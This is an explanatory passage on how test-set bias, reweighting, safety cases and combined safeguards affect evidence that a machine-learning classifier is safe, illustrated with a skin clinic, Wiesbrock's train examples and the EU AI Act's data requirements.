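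That conclusion is wrong. When a test set is a tiny share of all possible images, the correlation must be tiny however biased the selection is, because almost all the images, easy and hard, are outside the test set. This follows from the upper limit on the correlation given in their paper. A large test set with a five-point bias gives an estimate within about five points of the truth, whether it contains a millionth of all images or half of them.

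Their central point, that a larger test set does not reduce the bias, still holds after the correction. A bias of five percentage points may not matter much for software that sorts photographs into folders. But if the limit is one failure in 10,000, a bias of 0.01 percentage points equals the limit. As an example of how serious bias can be, Goldman and Tsotsos cite a survey with 250,000 respondents that was no more accurate than a random sample of ten.

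The clinic could avoid the bias by photographing every patient who comes in with a skin complaint, but it would have few examples of rare diseases. If 5% of 560 consecutive patients had melanoma, the clinic would have 28 cases, and even if the model caught all of them, the results would support only the claim that it misses fewer than about 10% of melanomas. The clinic would do better to keep adding melanoma cases after it had enough of the others, and to report the miss rate for melanoma separately.

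### Reweighting the results

Developers who cannot draw a random sample can sometimes correct for the mix of cases. Wiesbrock illustrates this with a network that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs gets an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses the opposite mix gets 86%. In Germany there are about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy on a random sample of the two would be

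$$\tfrac{3}{7} \times 85\% + \tfrac{4}{7} \times 95\% \approx 90.7\%$$

Either tester could have reached this figure by weighting the results for each animal. But the weighted result of the tester with 900 dogs relies heavily on only 100 cats. It is about as precise as a result from 465 random pictures, although the tester used 1,000.

Wiesbrock extends the idea to driverless trains. Developers list the conditions a train can meet, such as weather, types of track, signals and other vehicles, and estimate how often each combination occurs. They can then choose test cases in those proportions or reweight existing results.

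The correction works only if the network's failure rate is about the same for every case within a category. If most of the tester's cats are pale and the network fails more often on dark ones, correcting the ratio of cats to dogs will not help. Wiesbrock concedes that developers can rarely refine the categories that far, but argues that a rough model is better than none. Goldman and Tsotsos object that developers seldom have a reliable source for the true proportions, and that weighting cannot make up for a kind of image that is missing from the test set.

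The clinic could reweight its test results by disease, just as it could reweight its calibration cases, but this would not correct for any other differences between the patients it photographed and those it did not.

The average risk can also meet a safety limit while the risk for one group exceeds it. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a train is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion but one dark-skinned person in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average just about meets the limit, although the risk for dark-skinned people is twice as high as allowed. To show that the system is safe for both groups, the developer has to run the full number of tests for each.

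### Combining several kinds of evidence

Safety engineers usually write a safety case rather than rely on a test score alone. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, expects that measured failure rates usually won't be enough, because nobody knows exactly how often a car will meet each situation. Burton would add evidence about the model's specific weaknesses and about how well the rest of the system catches its errors.

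A second safeguard can greatly reduce the testing needed. If a network misses fewer than 1% of melanomas, and a nurse who checks its negative results misses fewer than 1% of those that remain, together they miss fewer than 1 in 10,000. The clinic could establish each figure with 299 tests without a miss, or about 600 instead of 30,000, though its confidence in the combined figure might be only 90%. But the nurse's tests would have to use melanomas that the network had missed, which are probably the hardest to recognise. A clinic with a good network would have very few of these. If it used ordinary melanomas instead, it would be assuming that the network and the nurse make unrelated mistakes.

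Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, get more information from each test image. They estimate how often a classifier fails on slight variations of an input, then weight the result by how often the system will meet inputs of that kind. They applied this method to underwater and ground vehicles. It can reveal failures that testing each image once would miss, but it depends on an estimate of what the vehicle will meet, so it does not fully answer Goldman and Tsotsos.

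Other methods borrowed from engineering add less evidence of safety. Software testers often measure how much of a program their tests have run, and the equivalent for a network is the share of its units that the test images activate. Goldman and Tsotsos cite experiments in which this share did not correlate significantly with a network's performance or robustness. They also point out that test images with the same biases as the training images could activate nearly every unit. Testers also plant known errors in a program and count how many their tests find, but nobody knows how to plant errors in a neural network that are as hard to find as its real ones.

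### What regulators ask for

For high-risk systems, Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires training, validation and test data that are relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also have statistical properties suited to the people on whom the system will be used. The Act sets no minimum number of images, but developers must assess whether they have enough data. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

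According to André and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration requires companies seeking approval for medical devices that use AI to report confidence intervals with their performance figures. These intervals show how uncertain the figures are because the test set is small, but not whether the test patients resemble those on whom doctors will use the device.
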